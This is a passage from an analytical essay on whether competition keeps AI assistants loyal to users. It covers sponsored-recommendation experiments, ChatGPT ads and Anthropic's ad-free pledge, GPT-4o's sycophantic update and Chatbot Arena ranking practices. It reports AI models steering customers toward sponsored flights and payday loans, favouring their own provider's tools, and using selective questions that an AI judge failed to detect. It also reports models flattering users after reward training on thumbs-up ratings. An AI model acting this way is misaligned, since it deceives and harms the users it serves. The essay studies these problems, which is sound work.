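Even a provider with good intentions may not get a loyal agent. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but many still recommended it sometimes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. A small firm that takes commissions but tells its agent to put customers first would need to test whether the agent does.

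The models also recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%). A review by someone who posed as a student would therefore have been too favourable to many of these agents for a surgeon to rely on.

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a travel blog article, objects that the models were only following instructions, and that the researchers treated the lowest price as best for the customer. A wealthy traveller might reasonably pay more for a better airline. The objection about price is weaker here than it would be in real life, because Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random, so the expensive airline was no better on average. The models were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that any company steers its users. But the instructions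 left the decision to the model, and Claude's near-total refusal to suggest payday lenders shows that a model can decline to make such suggestions.

A model may also favour its provider without being told to. *The Quiet Bundling*, on the Free Systems blog, reports that coding agents mostly built software on their own companies' products. Anthropic's Claude chose Anthropic's tools more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's essentially every time. When the researchers told each agent that the competitor's product was better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude did not. This bias may be unintended, since a model may simply be most familiar with its own company's tools, but it still makes the customer more dependent on the provider.

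### Steering through the questions an agent asks

An agent can also influence a purchase through the questions it asks before recommending anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated customers. Suppose two pairs of headphones have equally good batteries, but one is much more comfortable and the other is much better on a third feature. If the comfortable pair is sponsored, the agent can ask whether comfort or battery life matters more. A customer who cares mainly about the third feature may truthfully answer "comfort", and an honest adviser who sees only that answer will recommend the sponsored pair.

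In Li's test, a model asked a simulated customer one question, and the customer answered truthfully. The same model then recommended a product in a fresh session, with no information about which one was sponsored. After neutral questions, it chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. When the model was told to ask about the sponsor's strength and avoid the competitor's, the share rose to 70%. Twelve of the 40 customers ended up with a worse product and none with a better one. A milder instruction, which mentioned that the company would benefit but told the model to remain helpful, had no effect. The customers and their preferences were artificial, so the test shows only that the method can work.

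This steering would be hard to detect. An AI judge that checked whether the recommendations fitted the customers' answers approved all 20 manipulated conversations it saw. It detected the problem only when it also checked whether the question had covered the important difference between the products. A second opinion may not help either. Li gave all 120 saved questions and answers to a model from another company, and it made the same choice every time. A user comparing two agents would therefore do better to let the second ask its own questions than to paste in her conversation with the first.

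Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026) examines another influence that users can't see. According to Li, they varied which party a shopping agent was assigned to and concluded that the agent's role can itself bias it toward sponsors. So a shop's agent and a customer's agent may give different advice even if both run on the same model.

### A defence that users can type

Users may not have to leave a provider to escape its steering. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten openly available models and two from OpenAI, then added short requests to the customer's message. The most effective request was to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% on average in the open models, and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models.

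Telling the model to ignore any instruction to favour sponsors worked almost as well, leaving sponsored recommendations at an average of 4% in the open models. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser was less effective, leaving them at 20%, perhaps because some models treated this as role-play. For GPT-4o, the customer's request for a table worked better than anything the company did. It reduced sponsored recommendations from 45% to zero, while an instruction from the company to serve only the customer reduced them to 26%.

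This result is encouraging, because the request is free and anybody can make it. Maier and colleagues also expect price-comparison services to appear for AI assistants, as they did for airlines, and to limit the harm from steering for everyone. But the defence was tested under favourable conditions. The model could see both flights, price was what mattered, and the company had only hinted at what it wanted. A table can't include a hotel that the provider has left out of the search results, and asking for the cheapest book doesn't help a buyer find a good one. A provider could also respond by giving its model firmer instructions.

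Asking for a table also does little to discipline the provider. Customers who ask get the cheaper flight and have no reason to leave, so the company can keep steering everyone who doesn't know to ask. Financial advisers with bad records stay in business in much the same way, by serving clients who don't look them up.

A user's own agent could apply such precautions automatically. According to *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), shopping agents already tend to penalise products tagged "sponsored", which the bookshop's customers hardly did, although they favour products that a platform endorses. But an agent can penalise only the advertisements it recognises. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 publicly accessible online services that AI agents can use for tasks such as searching and shopping. It found evidence of advertising in only 0.57%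 of them, so the problem is still small. However, just 9.3% of the advertisements collected had an explicit label, and about two thirds of the links hid where they led. Even a perfectly loyal agent could therefore pass on a paid recommendation from one of these services without knowing it.

Payday loans are the main exception to Maier and colleagues' optimism. In their version of that test, the two OpenAI models named a payday lender or a similar loan in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. They did not try their requests on this problem, but they doubt that comparison would help, because somebody in financial distress cannot shop around and suffers the loss as soon as she follows the advice. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never suggested such a loan in the tests by Wu and colleagues, so a borrower could have found a safer adviser, but only if she had known to look for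 one before she needed the money.

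## Advertising in ChatGPT and the promise of an ad-free Claude

A borrower can choose a safer adviser before she needs the money only if somebody tells her which one is safer. Anthropic tried to do something similar for AI users with a television commercial in February 2026. A few days before OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised to keep them out of Claude and presented the difference as a matter of loyalty to users. The circumstances were unusually good for competition, because anybody could see the ads and, if they disliked them, try an ad-free rival at no charge.

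### How the companies came to disagree

Other AI assistants carried ads before ChatGPT did. *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, a note from the market research firm Forrester, dates Microsoft's first chatbot ads to September 2023 and Google's first tests in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, to May 2025. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, started selling ads in November 2024. Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in October 2024 that ads in chatbots were "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort".

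OpenAI announced its change of mind on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It said it would test ads in the free version and in Go, an $8-a-month subscription, but not in its more expensive plans. It also published five principles. Advertising would serve OpenAI's mission of making AI widely available and would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Conversations would stay private from advertisers, and users would control how OpenAI used their data and always have some way to avoid ads. OpenAI would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and would put users' trust ahead of revenue.

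Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos that OpenAI's move to test ads in ChatGPT felt early and that perhaps the company needed the revenue, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT*. But *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), a survey of ad designs, describes Google's own ads above, below and, in some countries, within AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results.

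Anthropic published its pledge, *Claude is a space to think*, on 4 February, together with a Super Bowl campaign whose slogan was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* describes a commercial in which a man asks an AI therapist about communicating with his mother, and the therapist ends up selling him a dating app for meeting older women. Particle News' *Anthropic's Super Bowl Ad Lifts Claude to No. 7* reports that Altman called the campaign "deceptive" and "clearly dishonest". He had a point, because the therapist slips the promotion into its advice, which OpenAI had promised not to do.

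ChatGPT's ads started on 9 February, the day after the game. That week, Forrester described Perplexity's ad business as apparently "on ice", and *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), an overview last reviewed in August, says that Perplexity "walked away entirely". Perplexity seems to have begun its retreat before ChatGPT showed any ads, so the retreat is not evidence of how ChatGPT's users reacted to them.

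OpenAI's ad business grew quickly, reaching annualized revenue of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers since launch and ads in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, but its figures of 63 in September and 26 new ones add up to 89. Anthropic's ad-free pledge was still on its website in early December 2026.

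### How an ad reaches a ChatGPT user

When someone on ChatGPT's free plan asks for ideas for a Mexican dinner party, a card labeled "Sponsored" may appear below the recipes, advertising a hot sauce from a grocery company.

According to OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, a system separate from the chat model chooses ads based on the topic and purpose of the conversation, the ad's text and web page, and hints from the advertiser about the conversations it wants to reach. Unless the user has turned personalisation off, the system may also use her past chats, what ChatGPT remembers about her, and the ads she has clicked or hidden. OpenAI says it shows no ads near conversations about health or politics, or to users it believes are under 18.

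If several ads qualify, they compete in a second-price auction. Each advertiser sets the most it will pay, either per click or for a given number of views, and the system weighs these bids by how relevant each ad seems. The winner pays roughly what it takes to beat the runner-up. On its help page for advertisers, OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. In a preliminary study, the search marketing firm SE Ranking ran 50,000 prompts and found that ChatGPT showed ads on 25% to 30% of the commercial ones, about as often as Google's AI Mode did (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*).

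The chat model doesn't normally see the ad, so a user who wants to ask ChatGPT whether the hot sauce is any good has to share the ad first. If the separation works as OpenAI describes, the model can't favour the sponsor, because it has no information about who the sponsor is. In the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues, by contrast, the models' instructions named the sponsors.

The format has grown since the launch.

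| | At launch, February 2026 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where ads appear | Below an answer | Also while ChatGPT generates an image, in a test |
| Which ad comes first | The most relevant | Depends on both relevance and bids |
| Advertisers in one placement | Usually one | Several, in a small test |
| How advertisers buy | A select group, each reportedly committing at least $200,000 | Self-service, open to small businesses |
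| Countries | 1 | 89 |

The second row shows a change in how OpenAI explains which ad users see first. Its launch statement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), told users that if there were several advertisers, they would see the one most relevant to their chat first. The help page now mentions bids as well. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports the test with several advertisers. In September OpenAI also began testing "business-sponsored agents" with some American advertisers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. Even with a clear label, an agent that answers questions on a sponsor's behalf is harder to tell apart from ChatGPT's own advice than a card advertising hot sauce.

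Anthropic had predicted something like this in its pledge, arguing that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets, and that they blur boundaries that used to be clear. But OpenAI has not changed its promise that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers, the promise that matters most for fidelity to users.

### The kind of advertising users can punish

Users know that a sponsored card below an answer is paid for, and they can scroll past it or leave if it annoys them enough. If a sponsor influenced the answer itself, they would see an ordinary recommendation and have no particular reason to leave, just as most customers of the persuading chatbot in the bookshop experiment had none. Users can therefore punish a provider for this hidden influence only after somebody else has exposed it.

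Ad labels don't help when the answers themselves are adjusted to favour a product. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users can't check whether OpenAI has subtly made such adjustments without access to ChatGPT's training data or fine-tuning.

They would also find it hard to tell from the answers. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, audited 1,536 responses to real shopping questions. When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a personal preference 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. An assistant that names a favourite could be very valuable to a sponsor. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated the same request, so a user can't infer much from one odd recommendation. Outside testers also have to use the same version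 that customers do, because ChatGPT's developer interface and its ordinary one shared on average only 12% of their source websites for the same question.

OpenAI would find it difficult to sell favourable answers secretly, because it would have to offer them to advertisers, and with 100,000 advertisers somebody would surely talk. Influence that advertisers don't buy would be easier to hide. A company could train its model on a measure of success that includes ad revenue, and the model might learn to steer conversations toward things to buy. OpenAI's principles rule this out, but outsiders cannot check whether it follows them.

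Punishing providers for visible ads might even encourage them to hide ads. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 conversations with chatbots and placed the same ad before the answer, at two points inside it, or after it. People who compared the versions tended to prefer positions that made the ads less noticeable. When the ads were labeled, preferences shifted toward the end of the answer, where OpenAI puts its ads. A provider that tested ad formats only by asking users which they preferred could therefore easily conclude that its ads should be harder to notice, even though noticeable ads are more honest.

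### Whether users moved

Claude gained users in February. *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026) gives estimates from the app data firm Appfigures that Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in mid-January to 116,000 in early February, when Anthropic began to tease the campaign, and to 225,000 at the height of the spike. EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic's Claude 11%* cites data from the bank BNP Paribas showing an 11% rise in Claude's daily users after the game.

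This is weak evidence that people were fleeing ads. Most of the growth in downloads came before ChatGPT had shown many people an ad, so the new users were reacting to the campaign rather than to ads they had seen in ChatGPT. Some of them may never have heard of Claude before, since Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad* puts the game's American audience at 125 million. A funny commercial about something else might have worked nearly as well. ChatGPT, which had its own Super Bowl commercial, gained 2.7% in daily users over the same period. Claude gained 11%, but ChatGPT almost certainly had more than about four times as many users, so it almost certainly gained more people.

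The larger jump came three weeks later and had another cause. On 27 February Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon after refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Claude ranked first in American app downloads the next day. It had reached seventh after the Super Bowl. Fortune (2026) describes a "Cancel ChatGPT" protest in which users posted guides to deleting their accounts and moving to Claude. It also reports that Claude's free active users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year and that daily sign-ups had quadrupled. Those figures cover the pledge, the commercial and the Pentagon dispute together, and would also include people who came for a new model or for products such as Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for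 office work.

The protest shows that many people will try another assistant when they are angry enough, though downloading a new one doesn't mean they stopped using the old one. It also suggests that ads angered them less than a military contract did.

In surveys, most people said they would put up with ads. Forrester polled 409 users of AI assistants in the United States, Britain and Canada between 6 and 9 February. 83% said they would keep using free versions despite ads, and 6% said they would switch to a paid one. Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust* cites another survey in which about four in five would accept ads in return for free access. Forrester's sample came from its own online panel and isn't representative, and people don't always predict well what will annoy them. Still, ChatGPT's users seem to have behaved as the surveys suggest. ChatGPT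 had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion a year later, though the number might have grown faster without ads.

OpenAI wrote in March that it saw "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few users dismissed the ads. In August it said its measures of trust had "remained strong". It was recruiting advertisers at the time and did not give the figures, so these statements deserve about as much weight as Anthropic's claim that ads would compromise an assistant.

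The best attempt to measure an effect is a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, which Rijo (2026) describes in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*. OpenAI introduced ads country by country, and the European Union had none until 24 August, so the researchers could compare countries with ads to EU countries without them. They used 60 weeks of data from 1,898 online shops. Within each shop, country and device type, they compared unpaid visits from ChatGPT with unpaid visits from Google search, so that anything affecting a whole shop would cancel out. After ads arrived, unpaid visits from ChatGPT fell by an estimated 6% to 8%.

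Something probably changed, but not necessarily the number of people using ChatGPT. Unpaid visits from ChatGPT also fall when a user clicks the sponsored card instead of a link in the answer, or keeps using ChatGPT for homework but shops elsewhere. The comparison with Google may also exaggerate the drop. If someone moves her shopping from ChatGPT to Google search, visits from ChatGPT fall and visits from Google rise, and the method counts both changes. OpenAI has the data to test this directly by following the same users before and after their first ads and counting how many stop coming back.

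Users who dislike ads also don't have to leave OpenAI. They can pay for Plus or Pro, or choose a free version without ads that has a lower message limit and lacks some tools, such as image generation. These options are good for users and give substance to OpenAI's promise of "choice and control." But the users most willing to act on their dislike of ads are also the ones OpenAI can most easily sell an upgrade to, so OpenAI may gain subscribers from their annoyance instead of losing customers.

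### Who pays for free users

OpenAI's answer to Anthropic is that ads pay for access. Of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025, only a reported 35 million subscribed to Plus or Pro. Serving the rest is expensive, and OpenAI says ads let it offer them better models and higher limits. For somebody who can't afford a subscription, a good assistant with ads below some answers may well be better than a worse one without ads. Anthropic acknowledges in its pledge that its choice involves tradeoffs and that other companies "might reasonably reach different conclusions".

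Kaiser and Schulze estimate that advertising currently brings in about $1 a year for each free ChatGPT user, while the computing to answer that user's questions costs about $5. So OpenAI loses about $4 a year on each free user before counting any other costs. A provider that loses money on a user has no profit from that user to protect by being honest.

OpenAI keeps free users because it expects them to be worth more later, as subscribers or as an audience for ads. According to Kaiser and Schulze, OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply about $40 of revenue per free user. If each free user still cost $5 a year, the profit would be about $2.90 a month per user. For a provider that could earn $2 a month by steering a user, as in the hotel example, honesty would be more profitable once about 3.6% of steered users left each month. The prospect of a large advertising business therefore gives OpenAI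 a reason to protect its users' trust now.

It also gives OpenAI a reason to make its ads work much better. In US traffic, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought shops $0.89 in revenue, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. Kaiser and Schulze estimate that a ChatGPT click is worth about $0.26 to an advertiser, but the largest publicly known account was paying $1.72, and advertisers won't keep overpaying forever. Rijo points out that the obvious remedy is to put ads inside the answers, which could make people trust ChatGPT less. OpenAI's promise to keep ads and answers separate will become more expensive to keep if its ad cards continue to perform this badly.

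### What Anthropic's pledge is worth

A promise of loyalty is informative if a provider that meant to break it would be worse off for having made it. Anthropic's pledge meets this standard reasonably well for visible ads. Users would notice the first sponsored link the day it appeared, and journalists covering the story could quote the slogan. The campaign would have wasted money, and the business customers who provide much of Anthropic's income might doubt its other promises.

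The pledge may be even more useful against hidden influence. Users can't inspect Claude's answers for bias toward sponsors, but they can find out whether Anthropic sells advertising, since a company can't recruit thousands of advertisers in secret. If no advertisers are paying, Anthropic has much less reason to slant the answers. The customers in Erlei's experiment chose better when they could see each model's objective, and knowing how a provider makes money is a rough substitute for that.

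However, keeping the promise currently costs Anthropic little. *Three Bets on AIs Future* (Charles River Associates, 2026), an analysis of app-store data up to December 2025, found that Claude earned over 40 times as much per mobile user as Gemini. Claude's total mobile revenue was 61% higher, though it had only about one twenty-fifth as many users. At ChatGPT's rate of about $1 per user a year, ten million free users would bring Anthropic $10 million in advertising. By the time of the pledge, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and Cowork had already brought in at least $1 billion, according to the company. The pledge is believable because it suits Anthropic's business, so users can learn little from it about what Anthropic would do if it had a billion free users to pay for. Forrester expects the ad-free policy to be temporary for that reason, and Altman's change of mind between 2024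 and 2026 is a precedent.

Anthropic's pledge has no end date, but the company says it might need to "revisit this approach", and in that case it promises only to be open about its reasons. It does not mention advance notice, or compensation for people who subscribed because of the pledge, and it names no outside auditor. It also concedes that ads users choose to see might avoid some of its objections.

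The wording covers sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers, and product placements that users did not ask for. Several other ways of steering a user fall partly or wholly outside it:

- Claude could favour Anthropic's own products, as it did in *The Quiet Bundling*, because these are not third-party placements.
- A company that builds its own shopping assistant on Claude could instruct it to favour sponsors, as the bookshop experiment did. The pledge does not say whether it binds businesses of this kind.
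- Claude could pass on a paid recommendation from an outside service that it consults, such as the unlabelled ads that Pouryousef and colleagues found.

The largest gap in the pledge is that it never mentions commissions on purchases. Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings from start to finish, and promises that the user rather than an advertiser will initiate them. The traveller in the hotel example initiated her own booking, so if Claude booked her the $180 room and the hotel then paid Anthropic a $24 commission, no advertiser would have started the conversation and no sponsored link would have appeared. The commission would go against the spirit of the pledge, in which Anthropic says that Claude's only incentive today is to give a helpful answer. But Anthropic does not promise to keep it that way, and writes only "We'd like to preserve that".

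## Providers that compete for approval: GPT-4o and Chatbot Arena

An assistant with no ads and no commissions can still put its provider's interests ahead of the user's. A provider that depends on subscriptions needs users to return each month, and they may be more likely to return to an assistant that agrees with them. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Users themselves reward sycophancy with good ratings and return visits, so competition could make it worse.

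### How an update made GPT-4o sycophantic

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update meant to improve the model's personality. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

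The explanation lies in how OpenAI trains its models. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, several *reward signals* rate them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. These signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

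A modest change in the weighting of training signals can change a model's behaviour, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user asks whether to quit his job and sell candles. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs count for 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model toward flattery in similar cases.

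OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory, had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was therefore probably one of several causes.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and its standard evaluations looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. It sided with the users and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI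 had just trained the model to win.

By Sunday, two days after the rollout, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good.

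This is good evidence for the optimistic case. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI withdrew a disloyal version within days, with no order from a court or regulator. But the problem was unusually easy to notice because the change was sudden and affected everyone at once. Anyone could compare that week's answers with the previous week's. If OpenAI had made the model slightly more flattering every month for two years, users would have had no such contrast.

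It is also hard to tell how much competition influenced OpenAI's decision. OpenAI doesn't mention customers leaving in its accounts of the decision, and it had other reasons to act, including concern about users' mental health. Fear of losing customers may still have played a part.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. According to Yiwen Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI claimed that the new model reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, among other improvements. Thousands of users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

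The evidence suggests that users wanted GPT-4o back for several reasons, not just for its flattery. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it for work. Some people had spent months learning how to get good results from it, and others found GPT-5 less creative. Many objected mainly to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they may not be representative of ordinary users. Wu, who studied 61,846 posts up to March 2026, also found a mixture of personal attachment, doubts about the replacement and complaints about how OpenAI had handled the change.

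The protesters were also defending the version that OpenAI had restored in April, not the one it had withdrawn. Users can reasonably want a warm assistant, and a warm model can still disagree with them. But providers can't easily tell warmth from flattery by looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, subscriptions and protests.

OpenAI did respond to users' requests. When it announced GPT-4o's final retirement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the protest had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. In September 2025, however, it had confirmed that ChatGPT could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. This may well have protected vulnerable people, but it overrode an explicit choice, and some users saw it as another reason to distrust the company.

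OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and didn't reverse the decision, as it had after earlier protests. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day, or about 800,000 people if that is a share of the 800 million who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025. They could cancel their subscriptions, but competition did little to help those who wanted this exact model, because only OpenAI could supply it.

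### People rate flattering advice more highly

Neither episode shows what users would choose if they could compare a flattering adviser with a critical one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026).

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Each participant then read a reply that either took the asker's side or agreed with the forum's users. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

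After a single live chat, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot felt 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

People nevertheless preferred the flattering advice. They rated its quality 9% to 15% higher, and in the live chats they trusted the flattering chatbot 8% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the flattering chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

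This is worse for the optimistic case than the bookshop experiment, where a steering chatbot was no less popular than a neutral one. If flattery makes users stay, the departure rate q in the earlier calculation becomes negative, and flattery is profitable even if the provider earns nothing else from it. With δ = 0.95, an honest provider can expect a total of $100 from the user who brings in $5 a month. If flattery keeps 1% more users from one month to the next, that total rises to about $123.

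There are good reasons to think the experiments overstate the problem. They compared an approving chatbot with a critical one and included no neutral adviser, so some participants may simply have disliked being criticized. A tactful chatbot that asked how the other person might have felt could have done better than the critical one. The researchers also measured participants' intention to return after a single conversation, and somebody who follows flattering advice and loses a friend might think less of the adviser a month later. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. That seems right for advice whose results are slow or unclear, but the experiments can't show whether users eventually learn from bad advice.

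In a separate test, 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, so the problem was not limited to one bad update. When Reddit's users had agreed that somebody was in the wrong, the models still took that person's side 51% of the time on average. The models, which the preprint lists, included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the bad update. The rollback in April 2025 therefore removed the excess that users had noticed, but probably left a good deal of flattery that they had not.

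Newer models have replaced most of these, and they seem to differ widely in how readily they contradict a user. BullshitBench, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether models object to questions that rest on nonsensical assumptions. Arena, which published the results, reports that the share of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91% across more than 80 models. Users who want a model that contradicts them can therefore find one. But the benchmark tests only one part of sycophancy, and a model that rejects a nonsensical question about physics may still tell a user that he was right to shout at his sister.

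### How votes become a ranking

Arena is better known for ranking AI models by what people like. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, then became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. That month it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

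A visitor to the site types in a question, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena could simply count how often each model wins, but that would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. It uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and video games. Each AI model has a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B is

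**P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))**

Arena calculates the ratings that best fit the votes. For example, a model that wins half its contests against an opponent rated 1300 would also be rated about 1300, while one that wins 60% of the time against an opponent rated 1100 would be rated only about 1170. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead wins only 53%.

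This arrangement removes one of the main obstacles to competition. Voters see an alternative answer, which users of a single assistant don't, and because the models are anonymous, a famous name doesn't help. But voters judge only the answers on the screen. They don't have to act on the advice, and they may not know whether it is true. If their tastes resemble those of the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a model can climb the ranking by agreeing with them.

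Voters also don't become customers of the providers they vote for. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* that anonymous comparisons don't allow for lasting preferences or switching between providers. They simulated a small market in which ten users took factual questions to competing models and came to favor those that had answered correctly. In one run, the most accurate model received 52% of the questions and the runner-up 15%. In another, the same model entered the market late and still received 36%. Competition strongly rewarded accuracy in these simulations, but the simulated users always knew whether an answer was right.

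### Llama 4 and the private tests

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, ranked above GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on Chatbot Arena. However, the version users had voted on was not the one the public could download. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta had entered a model customised "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the public version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

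Outsiders noticed this mismatch quickly, as the optimistic case would lead us to expect. But a user who chose Llama 4 for its ranking would have got a different model from the one that was ranked.

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a broader criticism. It examined two million contests between 243 models and found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model before publishing the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten models between January and March.

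Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score depends partly on luck. To check this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

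Training on the site's own data may help too. Companies receive many of the questions that visitors ask their models, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test modelled on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data did little to improve the model's performance on other tasks.

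Arena disputed much of this, replying that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It also said that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI instead of human voters. It pointed out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, and estimated the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site, and Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models.

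Arena has the better argument about the size of the statistical bias. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation that suggested much larger gains, but the result depended on how much they assumed the versions would vary. Their paper's figures are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Any gain from luck also shrinks once a model is public and collects new votes.

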